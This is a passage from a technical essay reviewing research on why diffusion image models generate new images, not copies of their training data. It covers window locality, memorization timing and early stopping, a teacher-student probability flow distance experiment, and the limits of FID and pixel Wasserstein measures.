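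As the noise falls, each window comes to match one training patch. Distant windows can match patches from different pictures, which produces a mosaic that appears nowhere in the training set. Suppose the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the window is 3 by 3 pixels. The exact optimum can generate only those two pictures, while the restricted one can generate any black and white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition, and a picture 32 pixels wide allows more than 65,000 such patterns.

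The restrictions also change the estimation problem. A colour patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 75 coordinates, compared with 3,072 for the full picture. A set of 50,000 pictures contains about 50 million patches, although neighbouring ones overlap.

To compare the formula with trained networks, Kamb and Ganguli measured how the networks' windows shrink during generation, set the formula's window size to match, and gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise. Across four collections of small images and two kinds of convolutional network, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that the formula predicts every pixel exactly.

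The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the windows are less than about 5 pixels wide, so two parts of a garment develop without information about how many legs it already has. Two such networks trained on different pictures would make this mistake equally often, so agreement between them would not reveal it.

Many image models also have attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for the exact copying formula. In many cases the network seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention to later work.

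Locality can't fully explain why networks don't copy their training images. A U-Net's windows can grow to cover the whole image, so the architecture permits copying, and U-Nets do copy when the training set is small.

### How long training lasts

The same network can generate new images early in training and copies later. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets on sets of 128 to 32,768 greyscale faces, each 32 by 32 pixels. At regular intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

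A network with four million parameters reached its best FID after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images n. It began copying training images after about 300 · n steps. With fewer than about 330 images, the network therefore starts to copy before its pictures are good. With 10,000 images, copying would begin only after three million steps. The delay was also proportional to n when every step used the whole training set, so it does not arise merely because a larger set takes longer to go through.

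Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the copying score, which at low noise consists of a smooth part, close to the true score, and a sharp disturbance around each training picture. Training fits smooth functions first. For a network with a frozen first layer and Gaussian data, their calculations gave the same pattern, with the smooth part taking a fixed time to fit and the rest taking a time proportional to n.

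Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same scaling in much larger networks. Their U-Nets had about 500 million parameters, more than enough to store their largest CIFAR-10 training set, whose 16,384 images amount to about 50 million numbers. After 262,144 steps, the share of outputs that were copies ranged from 1%, for the largest set, to 100%. When Favero and colleagues stopped training at the onset of copying, the network trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies.

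They also repeated the experiment with separate sets of only 2,048 faces per network and followed the networks through training. The two networks generated nearly identical images until they began copying their training images, and then each drifted towards its own training set. So networks can agree without 100,000 images if training stops early enough. But early agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because networks that have learned only the general look of a face will also agree.

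Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sequences from a random grammar like the one in Favero's thesis, and found that it could generate new sequences that were not accurate. With moderate training sets, the model had learned only the rules for short stretches when it began to copy its training data. Stopping training just before that point prevents copying, but the generated sequences still break the higher-level rules.

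Early stopping explains why the model doesn't copy its training images. Whether the smooth part it learns first is close to the true score depends on the distribution of photographs.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) also argue that the absence of copying in large models is largely explained, but that the accuracy of the distribution they learn is still an open question. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, larger networks began to copy training images sooner but reached a better score before copying began. A simple ratio of network size to sample size cannot explain both results.

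They also found that common measures don't detect when a model shifts from generating new images to copying training images. They computed the FID and a sliced Wasserstein distance on Inception features against both the training and the test images, and for each measure the two distances stayed almost equal throughout. The training and test sets are close in these distances, so by the triangle inequality any set of generated images is about equally far from both.

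Marion and Wu also doubt that convergence-rate theorems explain why real diffusion models succeed, because those theorems usually describe the network with the lowest training loss and keep it too small to copy the data. The 500-million-parameter networks support this objection. It applies only to the upper bounds, since the lower bounds hold for every estimator.

### An experiment with a known truth

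The nearest thing to a measured Wasserstein error for an image model comes from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Distillation via Probability Flow Distance*. A diffusion model can generate without fresh noise, and it then defines a fixed map Φ from starting noise to pictures. The probability flow distance between two distributions p and q runs both maps from the same noise z:

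PFD(p, q) = ( average over z of ‖Φ_p(z) − Φ_q(z)‖² )^(1/2)

Pairing the two images generated from the same noise z gives a transport plan, so W_1 ≤ W_2 ≤ PFD, and a small PFD guarantees a small Wasserstein distance. PFD is also easy to estimate because it is an average over random draws of z and doesn't require searching for the best plan. Averages over 10,000 draws hardly varied between batches.

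Samples alone can't provide such a guarantee, as the lists of random corners show. The probability flow distance also uses the exact map from noise to pictures for both distributions. Nobody has that map for photographs, so Zhang and colleagues trained a teacher network on CIFAR-10 and treated its output distribution as the true one. They then trained student networks with 0.9 million to 55.7 million parameters on between 64 and 65,536 of the teacher's pictures.

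The students' distance from the teacher fell as the number of pictures N grew. The curves for all network sizes nearly coincided when plotted against N divided by the square root of the number of parameters, so a network with four times as many parameters needed about twice as many pictures to reach the same stage. The FID did not track this progress and worsened at around 4,096 pictures, where the students' images looked poor but already matched the teacher's in colour and layout.

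When the true distribution is known, one can also measure the error that two networks share. Zhang and colleagues trained two students on separate sets of images, averaged their outputs for the same noise, and compared the average with the teacher's output. With 65,536 images, larger students had a smaller shared error but disagreed more with each other.

Most of these results use the distance between features from a network that detects copied images, so for those the guarantee covers only the Wasserstein distance between the features. Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance between raw pixels. With 32,768 or more images, networks of all sizes had nearly the same pixel error, although only the larger ones reproduced fine detail, a difference that viewers notice.

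The main limitation is that the teacher is a U-Net and most of the students are too, so they share its inductive bias. Photographs may be harder to learn than the teacher's pictures. The triangle inequality bounds a student's error on photographs by its distance from the teacher plus the teacher's distance from photographs, but the second distance is unknown.

A transformer student did worse than a U-Net of similar size with 2,048 to 32,768 images, but better with 65,536. The built-in biases of a convolutional network seem to matter most when data are scarce.

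### Images of known dimension

In their paper on diffusion models, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the prediction that intrinsic dimension determines the error. Like Pope and colleagues, they limited the dimension of their images by letting only k of the 128 inputs to the image generator BigGAN vary, with k = 10 or 100. For each of three subjects (basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish), they generated 11,000 images, reduced them to 28 by 28 pixels, and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of them. They then measured the FID between 256 images from the diffusion model and 256 held-out images, averaged over ten repetitions.

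The FID was lower for k = 10 at every sample size, and the gap widened slightly as n grew. Chakraborty and colleagues see this as precise agreement with their theorem. The results fit it, but they would also fit several other explanations:

- *Variety.* The upward bias of the FID in small samples is larger for more varied pictures, and pictures with 100 free inputs vary more than pictures with 10. With only 256 pictures, even a perfect generator would probably score worse at k = 100. A baseline of real pictures against real pictures would measure the effect, but the description of the experiment mentions none.
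- *Training time.* Every network trained for 50 passes through its data in batches of 64. That is about 800 steps for 1,000 pictures and 7,850 steps for 10,000, so the networks with more data also trained about ten times as long. In the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, pictures became good only after about 100,000 steps, though with a different optimizer.
- *General simplicity.* Restricting the inputs makes the pictures easier to learn in many ways at once, and the dimension is only one of them.

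The FID also limits what such a test can say about a theorem on Wasserstein distance. Suppose the Inception features change by at most L times the distance between two pictures. Then

FID ≤ L² · W_2²

where W_2 is the distance between the pixel distributions. If the theorem bounds W_2 by a constant times n^(-1/k), the FID is at most another constant times n^(-2/k). A high FID therefore proves that W_2 is at least √FID / L, but a low one proves nothing about W_2. And since the theorem's constants are unknown, no score at a single sample size could contradict it.

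The rate would be hard to see over this range. If the W_1 error were exactly proportional to n^(-1/k), going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures would lower it by 21% at k = 10 and by 2% at k = 100. Measuring W_1 instead of the FID would not work either, because at these sample sizes the error in estimating W_1 would hide the model's own error.

### Closeness in pixels

Experiments so far show that the distribution of photographs is much easier to learn than the worst case, and that networks have inductive biases suited to it. They don't settle whether a good generator has a small W_1 error. No experiment appears to have shown one in pixel space for natural images, and the evidence people usually cite measures other things.

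A viewer who judges pictures one at a time can tell whether each is plausible, but not whether the model produces each kind in the right proportion. Wrong proportions can make W_1 large. The FID compares averages of features. Agreement between two networks shows how close their distributions are to each other, but not to the true distribution.

Pixel distance also matches visual similarity poorly. If a 32 by 32 picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value jumps from one extreme to the other. The two pictures are at opposite corners of the cube, 55.4 apart, but few viewers would notice the difference. If the true distribution always gave the first picture and a model always gave the second, the model would have the largest possible W_1 error. The teacher experiment showed the opposite mismatch, since student networks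 that differed visibly in detail had nearly the same pixel error.

A generator can produce good individual pictures without being close to the true distribution in W_1. If "good" means that the model has the right distribution, a small W_1 error is a reasonable requirement, but nobody knows whether any image model meets it. Trained models therefore do not contradict the lower bounds, which hold for the worst distribution in a class and not for photographs in particular.

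Measuring the error on photographs would require something like the exact description of the true distribution available in the teacher experiment, or a proven restriction on that distribution strong enough that a sample would be enough to estimate the error.
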